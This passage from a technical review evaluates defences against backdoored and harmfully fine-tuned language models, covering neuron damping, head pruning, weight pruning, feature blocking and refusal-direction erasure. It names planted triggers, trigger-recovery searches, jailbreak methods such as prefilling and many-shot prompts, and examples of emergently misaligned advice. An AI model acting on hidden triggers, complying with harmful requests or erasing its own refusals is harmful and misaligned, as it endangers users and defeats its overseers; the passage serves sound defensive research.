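The baseline for these rates is a clean model's error rate on the same reviews, not zero. Zhao and colleagues found that a clean BERT mislabels 25% of the reviews with altered grammar and 18% of those in Bible style, probably because rewriting loses some of the meaning. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points of the ASR for grammar and 18 for style. Gradient pruning removed 10 of the 16 points for grammar, and reinforcement learning removed 7 of the 18 for style.

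Choosing the right heads explains only part of these gains, since random deletion removed 4 points for grammar and 3 for style. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning left an ASR of 33.4% for grammar and 28.2% for style, and in each case only one of the six pruning strategies did better. The rankings are also uncertain. The figures for PURE and for fine-tuning match those of Zhao and colleagues exactly, but the two papers describe test sets of different sizes (872 and 6,730 reviews). A difference of one or two points between PURE and a newer method may therefore not be meaningful.

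### How DeCNIP edits a chat model

A chat model has no summary token and no fixed list of labels, so PURE can't be applied to one directly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* presents DeCNIP, which edits neurons in the MLP layers of generative models. It is for a defender who has the weights but not the training data or the trigger. The backdoors in its tests all make a model comply with harmful requests.

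DeCNIP begins by searching for a string that works like the trigger. The researchers had noticed that in Llama 2, a harmful request with a trigger resembles other harmful requests in the first layer but looks more like a harmless request by the last. DeCNIP therefore looks for a string m that makes the model's output on harmful prompts x resemble its output on benign prompts y:

minimise over m:  Σ CrossEntropy( f(m + x), f(y) )

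Here f is the model's output distribution, so the search compares the model's outputs directly and its internals only indirectly. It starts from three exclamation marks and swaps tokens much as Greedy Coordinate Gradient does. After each round, it tests the string on harmful prompts and accepts it if the attack success rate exceeds a threshold.

The second step picks out what the researchers call backdoor critical neurons. For each neuron, let T be its average activation on harmful prompts with the accepted strings. Let N be the midpoint between its average on harmful prompts without them and its average on benign prompts. DeCNIP selects a neuron if it meets either of two rules:

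- Over-activation: N and T are both positive, T − N > η, and (T − N) / N > λ.
- Sign change: N and T have opposite signs, and |T − N| > η.

For Llama 2, the thresholds are η = 1 and λ = 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 meets the first rule, because it gains 1.5, or 75%. One that rises from 8 to 9.5 gains the same amount but only 19%, so DeCNIP doesn't select it. A neuron that goes from −0.5 to 0.8 meets the second rule. Neither rule selects a neuron whose activation falls from 3 to 1, although a trigger could work by lowering the activation of neurons that support refusals. Damping couldn't repair that, because it would weaken those neurons further.

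An MLP layer in these models has three weight matrices, and DeCNIP applies the rules to the outputs of all of them. For the gate matrix it uses only the over-activation rule, because the function that follows suppresses most negative values. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of neurons on average, by a damping factor. It works through the layers in order and measures each one after editing those before it.

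Leaving one matrix untouched usually made the backdoors harder to suppress. The output matrix had the largest effect: leaving it untouched raised the attack success rate of one backdoor in Llama 3.1 from 0.4% to 11.1%.

### DeCNIP's results against other defences

The researchers planted four backdoors in each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two attacks use fine-tuning: VPI, with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", and SleeperAgent, with the trigger "Current year: 2024". The other two, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, alter the weights directly. The test set had 712 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if one classifier labelled the reply unsafe and another labelled it as following the request.

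| Defence | What it does | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the poisoned model as it is | 65.18% |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight with only four bits | 52.27% |
| CROW | Trains the model to keep its activations consistent between layers | 44.60% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious tokens while the model writes | 37.91% |
| PURE | Deletes low-variance heads and evens out attention | 31.83% |
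| Gradient pruning | Deletes heads with small gradients, as in Chapagain and colleagues | 31.09% |
| Ordinary pruning | Deletes the weights with the lowest Wanda scores | 29.86% |
| Safety fine-tuning | Trains the model further on safe replies | 22.61% |
| DeCNIP | Damps the selected neurons | 2.90% |

CROW is based on the finding, summarised in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), that a trigger makes a backdoored model's hidden states unstable from one layer to the next. CROW uses small adversarial disturbances to train the model against this instability, so it needs neither the trigger nor a clean model.

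Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. PURE and gradient pruning were designed for classifiers. The researchers ran CROW with its default settings but chose DeCNIP's thresholds separately for each model. Ordinary pruning is meant to make models smaller, so there is no particular reason to expect it to remove a backdoor.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | No defence | Ordinary pruning | Safety fine-tuning | CROW | DeCNIP, detected strings | DeCNIP, original trigger |
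|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.36% | 20.93% | 54.06% | 52.43% | 9.39% | 10.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.08% | 37.02% | 52.67% | 56.89% | 0.26% | 0.18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.01% | 25.56% | 2.05% | 17.60% | 4.43% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.92% | 32.50% | 1.22% | 48.75% | 0.39% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.55% | 33.27% | 3.06% | 47.33% | 0.01% | 0.24% |

The figure of 0.01% for Qwen3 is probably a mistake, because the same paper's results for the four separate attacks average 2.08%. Those for Llama 3.1 average 0.48%, not the reported 0.26%. With both corrections, DeCNIP's mean ASR is about 3.35% instead of 2.90%, which hardly changes the comparison.

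Safety fine-tuning did better than DeCNIP with detected strings on Gemma, where the attacks had initially worked on only 30% of requests, so there was less to remove. Fine-tuning also lowered the ASR to about 1% on Qwen2.5 and 3% on Qwen3, and its poor average comes almost entirely from the two Llama models. Despite the low ASR, fine-tuning was a poor repair for Qwen2.5, which lost nearly all its ability to write code.

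DeCNIP did worst on Llama 2, where the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 1.8% for SleeperAgent to 15.0% for VPI. On the larger Llama 2 70B, it cut the average ASR across the four attacks from 56.53% to 7.33%. The method therefore isn't limited to small models, although one larger model from the same family is modest evidence that it scales.

### Whether DeCNIP finds the backdoor

The strings that DeCNIP recovers look nothing like the planted triggers. For example, it recovered "courthouseinement below" for "Discussing OpenAI" in Llama 3.1, and "Lighting derived!" for "cf". The recovered strings worked about as well as the planted triggers, with an average attack success rate of 80% on Llama 2, compared with 82% for the originals. But they may be generic jailbreaks, like those that gradient searches found in ToxScreen.

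Trying the strings on clean versions of the same models would help to show whether they depend on a backdoor, because a string that also works on a clean model doesn't. The researchers report no such test. They also don't report how often the poisoned models answer harmful requests without a trigger, which makes it hard to interpret their finding that fragments of a trigger activate the backdoor. A poisoned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 32% of requests when the fragment "gic", from "BadMagic", was used, but the poisoning may have weakened its refusals in general.

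Even so, edits based on the recovered strings seem to work against the planted triggers. The paper is ambiguous on this point because it describes the two DeCNIP columns as results on detected and on original triggers, which could refer to the strings that guided the edit, the strings in the test prompts, or both. If the labels refer to both, no edit based on recovered strings was tested against the planted trigger. A separate experiment with different damping factors makes that unlikely. Its results at the default setting match the detected-strings column, and its ASR with no damping equals that of the planted trigger, so the test prompts probably contained the planted trigger.

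Damping the neurons that a jailbreak relies on could also weaken a backdoor trigger, if the trigger uses some of the same neurons to get past refusals. This would be useful against backdoors that bypass refusals, but there is little reason to expect it to work on a backdoor that writes insecure code or uploads a user's credentials, because neither behaviour has to get past a refusal.

The damping experiment also casts doubt on how specific the selected neurons are. Each column below gives the ASR for the VPI backdoor. A damping factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

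| Damping factor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.42% | 4.17% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 2.36% | 4.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.97% | 4.72% | 4.75% |
| 0.25 | 1.81% | 41.67% | 8.61% |
| 0.5 | 15.28% | 68.47% | 15.00% |
| 1 | 86.53% | 78.47% | 26.53% |

Deleting the selected neurons, with a factor of 0, almost eliminated the backdoor in Llama 3.1 but also cut the model's score on a coding test from 49% to under 1%. Deleting neurons that served only the backdoor would not have lowered the coding score. DeCNIP's success therefore depends on weakening important neurons enough to stop the backdoor without ruining the model. The experiments also lacked a control that damped an equal number of other neurons with similar weights, so how much the two selection rules contribute is unknown.

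The paper gives two values for the damping factor, 0.01 in its list of settings and 0.1 as the default in the text. The main results match 0.1, and using 0.01 on Qwen3 would destroy nearly all its coding ability. The researchers also chose 0.1 based on the same benchmarks they use for their main results, which may make those results somewhat optimistic.

Another setting, the threshold for accepting a string, is 90% of the original trigger's ASR, which the defender isn't supposed to know. In DeCNIP, this threshold is 79% for the VPI backdoor in Llama 2 but 19% for JailbreakEdit in Gemma. A defender who used 79% for both would reject every string found in Gemma, where the best reached only 57%, while one who used 19% might accept weak strings in Llama 2 and select neurons from poor evidence. A fixed threshold might still work, but these experiments don't test one.

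The attacker and defender also draw on the same dataset. The researchers planted at least the BadEdit and VPI backdoors using JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and DeCNIP uses 50 requests from the same set to find strings and score neurons. In a preliminary study they planted backdoors with half of the set and tested them with the other half, but they don't say whether the main experiments kept the attacker's requests separate from the defender's. DeCNIP may therefore have measured activations on the same requests used to plant the backdoor. The ASR tests use requests from two other benchmarks, so the repair extends to new prompts. A real defender would still have to guess what kind of request the attacker used.

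### Tracing backdoors to attention heads

DeCNIP edits only MLP layers, but other researchers have traced backdoors in chat models to attention heads. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, assume that the defender knows the trigger. They record each head's average output on triggered prompts, then insert that average while the model reads a clean prompt. A head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the backdoored answer y′:

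score = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/|y′|) − P(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|)

The exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens, |y′|. Yu and colleagues average this score over many prompts and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. In each of two models, they tried this on three backdoors: one that changes the label of a news story, one that makes the model refuse every request, and one that makes it comply with harmful requests.

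| Model and backdoor | ASR with no heads removed | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

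The paper's abstract states that removing about 3% of heads, roughly 32 in these models, cuts the ASR by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six backdoors. The refusal backdoor in Llama 2 helps explain the failures. Inserting one head's triggered output raised the probability of each token in the planted refusal by about 20%, but removing the top-scoring head left the ASR at 100%. A head can score highly even if the backdoor works without it, because the score measures whether the head can promote the backdoor.

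An independent replication, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that the 69.5% in the table is too favourable to pruning. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as an attack only if it contained the exact refusal the backdoor was trained to give. With 32 heads removed from Llama 2, the replication found that phrase in 65% of triggered replies to new prompts. Another 58 of the 256 replies used variants such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When the replication counted every kind of refusal, the attack success rate was about 99%. Removing heads from Qwen2.5 restored some good answers but also made the model worse on ordinary prompts.

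*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a much larger effect from single heads. Its method plants known backdoors in a suspect model because they tend to cluster with any unknown one. In the layers most important to the backdoors, making one head attend evenly to all earlier tokens cut the ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yu and colleagues, because merged backdoors may rely on a few shared heads more than a single backdoor does, and evening out a head's attention is a different edit from deleting its output.

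Other evidence suggests that attention heads are only part of the mechanism. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified MLP modules as the most important components, and *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* found that the association between trigger and behaviour is stored redundantly across MLP layers. This redundancy would explain why a backdoor can still work after a defender removes dozens of heads.

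Gradient scores can also pick out the wrong components. In the language-switching models of *LLM Forensics*, some features in late layers scored high because they helped produce the French reply, even when changing them did not control the backdoor.

Some of the components that a backdoor relies on are also used in the model's normal operation. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with backdoors that switch the output language. The heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. If the two groups are the same size, 31% to 60% of the trigger heads also help with ordinary language choice, so pruning them could damage it.

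Another defence repairs attention heads instead of deleting them. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* found that heads in backdoored models become unusually similar to one another when a trigger is present. Its defence realigns the suspect heads and fine-tunes them individually, which could preserve their normal functions.

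## Pruning against harmful behaviour that has no trigger

Some poisoned fine-tuning changes how a model behaves in general, for example by weakening its refusals or causing emergent misalignment. There is no trigger to find, so the defender can measure the attack success rate (ASR) by asking harmful or open-ended questions, but can't look for the cause by comparing activations with and without a trigger. A model that has lost its refusals answers harmful requests with much the same knowledge and language skills it uses for everything else, so there may be few weights that can be pruned safely.

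### Deleting weights after harmful fine-tuning

Antidote lets providers repair a model after customers mix harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data. Earlier defences changed the model's safety training or the fine-tuning itself. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found that these defences failed when fine-tuning used a high learning rate or many passes through the data, which some tasks need. *Antidote* instead prunes the model after fine-tuning. The provider calculates Wanda scores (weight size times input size) on 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, then sets the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero.

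The researchers gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, mostly film reviews from SST-2. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 1,000 new harmful requests for which a moderation model judged the answer unsafe.

| Harmful share of training data | ASR, no defence | ASR, Antidote | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 95.9% | 93.6% |
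| 5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 61.2% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 79.4% | 64.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| 50% | 80.2% | 64.5% | 93.7% | 91.7% |

The model was already unsafe without any poison, with an ASR of 52%, and Antidote did not lower that. It undid between 55% and 67% of the damage that the harmful examples added to this baseline. It also limited the harm better than the alternatives when training was aggressive. At the highest learning rate tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the ASR was 69% with Antidote and 80% with no defence. It was 77% with Lisa, a defence that alternates between the customer's data and safety data.

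There is little evidence that Antidote finds weights specific to harmful answers. When Huang and colleagues computed the scores on benign examples instead of harmful ones, the average ASR rose only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Ranking weights by size alone, without any examples, gave 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for 1,000 harmful examples. Undefended models in similar tests had an ASR of about 78% or 79%, so most of the reduction seems to come from deleting large weights of any kind.

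As the share of weights Antidote deleted rose from 1% to 25%, the ASR fell from 74% to 57%, but task accuracy also fell from 95% to 80%. On GSM8K with the default learning rate, Antidote lowered the ASR from 78% to 65%, but the model gave over a quarter fewer correct answers. This trade-off isn't surprising, since a Wanda score doesn't measure whether a weight makes a harmful answer more or less likely, and Antidote doesn't protect the weights that matter for ordinary tasks.

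### Copying safety neurons from a reference model

A provider that still has the safe version of its model can replace damaged weights instead of deleting them. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, do this in three steps, working on the LoRA adapter that carries the safety training:

1. They build an extra-safe reference model by exaggerating the effect of preference training, in which a model learns to favour safe answers over unsafe ones.
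2. They find the neurons in the reference that contribute most to safe answers, and keep the top 20%.
3. They compare these neurons with the same neurons in the customer's model, layer by layer. The layers that have changed most are the likeliest to receive the reference's values.

The reference in the first step comes from extrapolation:

W_reference = W_preference + β · (W_preference − W_supervised)

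Here W_supervised is the adapter after training the model to imitate safe answers, and W_preference is the adapter after preference training. A larger β moves the reference further in the direction that preference training took. No step requires further training of the customer's model.

Yi and colleagues tested pruning on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 fine-tuning examples from SST-2, of which 1% to 30% were harmful. With 1% harmful data, the ASR fell from 34% to 8%, and with 30% it fell from 74% to 27%. The average ASR across five levels of poisoning fell from 61.1% to 22.8%, while task accuracy stayed at about 95%. On GSM8K, the ASR fell from 53% to 15% and accuracy rose from 51% to 56%.

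These improvements are much larger than Antidote's, although the two papers use different models and amounts of data. NLSR also has the advantage of a safe model to copy from. A provider can reasonably be expected to have one, and unlike going back to the original model, NLSR keeps what the customer paid to train.

NLSR's effectiveness depends heavily on the model's earlier safety training. It lowered the ASR only from 53% to 47% for a model trained just to imitate safe answers, but from 55% to 17% for one trained with KTO, a form of preference training. Yi and colleagues suggest that imitation builds weaker safety into the neurons. Imitation may also leave little for NLSR's extrapolation step to amplify.

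### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

Antidote and NLSR are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests again. B-TAP, by Orgad and colleagues, is meant to leave the model unable to write a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse. It deletes weights whose signed scores show that they support harmful answers, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks.

The researchers took 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had a jailbroken copy of each model answer them. They used 412 harmless instructions with answers to choose which weights to protect. The method then deleted about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or some 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. Before it excluded the protected weights, the candidates for deletion ranged from 0.0007% of weights in the largest model to 0.004% in the smallest. Antidote, by comparison, deletes 20%.

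In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues pruned unpoisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, then attacked them with jailbreaks. The jailbreaks stand in for poisoning that removes refusals, since both lead a model to answer harmful requests. The StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (full and specific help). The test used 150 requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech.

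| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 fake examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Base64 encoding | Model can't decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

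Each cell gives the average score before and after pruning. Most reductions exceed 85%, but Llama's harmfulness score fell by less than half when the prompt contained 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with bad requests. The last row is the closest to accidental poisoning. Pruning before the harmless fine-tuning prevented most of the increase in Llama's score, but lowered the largest Qwen model's score by only about a third.

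The hardest test combines two attacks, deleting the weights behind the model's refusals and writing the first words of its answer for it (prefilling). On AdvBench requests held back for choosing settings, pruning could reduce Llama's harmfulness by 97% without lowering its accuracy on trivia questions by more than ten percentage points. On the 150 separate test requests, its harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, or about 48%. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Part of the gap between 97% and 48% may arise because the 97% figure uses the best setting within the accuracy limit. Even so, a defender should expect the method to do worse on requests unlike the ones used to calibrate it.

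The reductions depend on which weights the method picks. In the control described earlier, deleting an equal number of random weights hardly changed harmfulness. Deleting the next weights in the ranking reduced it less than deleting the top-ranked ones, especially under the strongest attack. Orgad and colleagues also tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way and could not separate it from the model's other abilities. So the method doesn't just remove whatever behaviour its calibration data contains.

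The deleted weights are few, but they are spread over several layers. For refusals, pruning within five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as pruning throughout the model. For harmful answers in Llama, the researchers needed a span of 16 of the 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no span of half the layers was enough. These results fit the localisation hypothesis in that a small set of weights is necessary for the behaviour, but a defender can't find those weights by searching for a single harmful layer.

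### Transfer between kinds of harm

A defender who prunes against one kind of harmful answer would like the edit to work on other kinds too. To test this, Orgad and colleagues sorted the AdvBench requests by topic and calibrated the method on one topic at a time. They removed from the calibration set any request that also belonged to the test topic. For example, when they calibrated on malware and tested on privacy, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

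Pruning the weights chosen using any one harmful topic substantially reduced harmful answers on every other topic. For example, weights chosen using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on causing physical harm. The weights chosen for different harmful topics consistently overlapped, but they had almost no overlap with the weights chosen for answering trivia questions.

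Trivia is a weak comparison, though, because a trivia answer is a few words long and a harmful answer is often a list of instructions. Some of the overlap between harmful topics could reflect this shared format. Protecting the weights that matter for ordinary instructions should remove much of that effect, but a comparison with long, harmless instructions would be more convincing. The transfer in behaviour is stronger evidence than the overlap, and means the defender doesn't need examples of every misuse. However, pruning with fewer than 50 calibration examples often damaged the model's general ability.

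### Why safety training makes harmful weights easier to separate

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning works better on models with more safety training. The next table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than ten percentage points. For the last column, the researchers first removed the model's refusals, so pruning can't score well by making the model refuse more often.

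| Model | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusals also removed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, early pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, end of pretraining | 77.6% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised training | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 57.2% | Not tested |
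| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, pretrained | 97.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 96.3% | 96.6% |

The OLMo models are the most informative because they are successive stages of one training run. After supervised training, in which the model imitates good answers, pruning seems to work mainly by increasing refusals, and most of the benefit disappears when the researchers remove the refusals. After preference training, pruning reduces harmfulness whether or not the model can refuse. The instruction-tuned Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, seems to respond to pruning like the supervised OLMo model.

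The proposed explanation has two stages. Safety training first teaches the model to refuse, but leaves the weights that produce harmful answers mixed up with those used for everything else. Longer training then concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a smaller, more separate set of weights. This could also help explain why NLSR did so badly on a model that had only supervised safety training. But Orgad and colleagues can't tell whether preference training itself causes the change or any further training on safety data would do the same.

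Pruning worked about as well on the pretrained Qwen model as on the instruction-tuned one, although the paper describes a substantial benefit from alignment in every model family. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data already contained refusals. Before pruning, the pretrained model refused or added a warning to 48% of requests, but an intermediate OLMo checkpoint did so for 45% and was still hard to prune. After pruning, the rate rose to 83% in Qwen and fell to 13% in OLMo. A defender might therefore get an early sign of whether pruning is likely to work by checking whether it makes the model refuse more.

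Pruning also worked better in larger models. It could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It could in the 7-billion version, but with a significant trade-off, and it worked best in the two largest models.

### Pruning before fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment

If different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same weights, training a model to give bad advice on one subject could strengthen those weights and affect its behaviour everywhere. Orgad and colleagues offer this as an explanation of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a compatible explanation, that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find than misbehaviour confined to one subject.

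The shared-weights explanation predicts that deleting the weights before fine-tuning should keep the bad behaviour from spreading. The researchers tested this with three datasets of 6,000 examples each, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports:

1. They fine-tuned a normal model on 5,000 examples from one dataset.
2. They had this model answer the remaining 1,000 prompts, which produced fresh examples of bad advice.
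3. They used those answers to score the weights, and pruned the original model, which had never seen the bad data.
4. They fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice and compared it with the model from the first step.

They then asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training task, such as what to do when bored. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it scored below 30 for alignment, scored above 50 for coherence, and was outside the subject of the training data. Without the last condition, a model trained on risky financial advice would count as broadly misaligned for giving a reckless answer about making money.

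Pruning substantially reduced the rate of such answers in all three models. Orgad and colleagues give the rates only in a bar chart, so the exact reduction is hard to state. For comparison, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which supplied the datasets, reports misalignment rates of up to 36% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one of Orgad and colleagues' examples, a user said she had had enough of her husband. A Qwen model trained on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model, after the same training, suggested couples therapy.

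In most cases, pruning with data from a different subject worked about as well. For example, pruning weights chosen using bad financial advice also protected a model trained on bad medical advice. Deleting random weights of similar size did not help. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour, but it did not spread as far. On the prompts used for pruning, they gave bad advice as readily as the unpruned models.

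The results probably somewhat overstate how well the method works when the pruning and training data share a subject, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest misalignment in that case. This objection applies less to the results where the subjects differ.

When the researchers pruned a model using AdvBench answers and then fine-tuned it on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. So the weights for complying with harmful requests apparently differ from those that make bad advice spread, even though each set works across several subjects. A defender would need to prune separately against each problem.

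The researchers pruned a healthy model and then trained it on bad data, so the experiment tests prevention rather than repair. It doesn't help someone who has downloaded a model that is already misaligned. A provider could in principle prune its base model once, using bad advice it had collected itself, before customers fine-tuned it on data that nobody had fully checked. The success across subjects makes this plausible. But Orgad and colleagues present their pruning as a way to study how models work, not as a defence ready to deploy. It has side effects on neighbouring topics, and fine-tuning on harmful examples partly restores what it removed.

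### Restoring attention heads from the base model

An exploratory forum post from 2026 describes a method closer to repair. The author started with a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to give bad medical advice. The author gave this model and its clean base model the same question, and copied the outputs of selected components from the base model into the misaligned one as it generated its answer.

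To choose the components, the author divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. A search tested the most promising ones on multiple-choice medical questions, then added them to the selection one at a time, keeping each only if it made safe answers more likely without lowering a score on science questions too much. The final selection was 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28.

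On 36 new medical questions, the misaligned model gave 3 safe answers. Restoring the 17 heads raised this to 27, compared with 30 for the clean model, and cut unsafe answers from 29 to 1. Putting three examples of safe answers in the prompt, which needs no access to the model's internals, raised safe answers to 23 but left 9 unsafe ones. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of training, restoring 14 components raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, although the author first had to loosen a setting chosen for Qwen.

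Pruning the components that the adapter had changed most did not work best. This agrees with earlier evidence from backdoors that the weights which reveal a behaviour may not be the ones to edit.

These results come from two models and one random seed, so they are only suggestive. The edit also isn't permanent, because both models must run side by side for every answer. All the test questions were medical, so the experiment shows that the edit removed the bad advice, but not how it affected misbehaviour on other subjects, which Orgad and colleagues measured. The two approaches would suit different defenders, because someone who wanted to keep a narrow behaviour and stop it from spreading would have no use for an edit that also removed the behaviour.

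### Blocking internal features during training

A developer who controls the fine-tuning can also discourage misalignment while training is under way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, do this with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They first fine-tune one model on bad financial advice until it becomes misaligned, and use it to find the features responsible:

1. They run the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and list the features whose average activation has changed most.
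2. They strengthen each feature's change in the original model to see if it misbehaves, and reverse it in the misaligned model to see if it improves. They keep the features that pass both tests.
3. They rank these features by how much they can change behaviour without making too many answers incoherent, and keep the best 20.

They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model with a penalty added to the usual training loss:

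L_total = L_fine-tuning + λ · L_block

L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ_base)² + Σ max(0, zₖ_base − zₖ)² ]

Here zₖ is the activation of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ_base is its activation in the original model on the same text. The first sum covers features that rise with misalignment, and the second covers features that fall. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction, so it does not restrict other changes to the model. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

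In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised misalignment on unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. The rate was 21% with the penalty weight λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. The penalty acts on layer 20 of 32, and later layers could learn to work around it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

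The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of training data. Across six subjects, including bad health advice and insecure code, one setting reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became about 4% less likely to give the bad advice the training was meant to teach. The abstract's claim of up to 95% with no loss of quality is therefore slightly overstated. The choice of features matters, because penalising random ones had little or no effect.

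Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared blocking the features with four other methods. One penalises drift from the original model's outputs. Another, inoculation prompting, puts an explicit request for the bad behaviour in the training prompts. The other two steer the model's activations, either during training or afterwards. For the same loss of the trained behaviour, blocking the features reduced misalignment more than any of these methods.

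However, this result depends on short training. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the model on the data once. When they continued for longer, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. It still returned when they froze the layers after layer 20, so changes to those layers weren't the main cause. Replacing the model's layer-20 activations with those of the original model removed the misalignment again. The misalignment apparently came from other features, at or before that layer, that the penalty didn't cover. The researchers searched again and found some of these features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower for longer.

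Pruning before fine-tuning could fail in a similar way, because further training can give the deleted weights new values unless the developer holds them at zero.

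## Removing a direction instead of deleting weights

Pruning works best when a behaviour depends on a few weights. Some backdoors involve most of a model's layers, so if a defender deletes one part, the others can still produce the behaviour. Instead of deleting weights, the defender can change them so that none can add a particular vector to the residual stream.

### Many weights, one direction

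*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* reports what happened when researchers undid parts of the poisoned fine-tuning in a backdoored Llama 2 7B. Undoing the changes to the attention layers left the backdoor working, while undoing the changes to all the MLP layers removed it. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers was not enough, wherever those layers were, unless the researchers also undid the attention changes there. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers. The paper also states that a change in any single layer can activate the backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-layer threshold, but either result would hinder a defender looking for one faulty layer.

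The residual stream may explain this, because each layer reads only the sum of what earlier layers wrote. Suppose that a model writes an insult whenever this sum points far enough in a certain direction. Twenty layers could each push the sum slightly that way, and removing a few of the pushes might still leave enough to trigger the insult. It would matter little which layer made which push, as in the shuffling experiment. The weights behind the pushes may have nothing in common except the direction they write along.

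Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusals in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's residual stream over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Erasing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request for the benefits of yoga.

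### Weight orthogonalisation

Arditi and colleagues made the erasure permanent by editing the weights. Weight orthogonalisation changes a matrix so that it can no longer write along a chosen direction r:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

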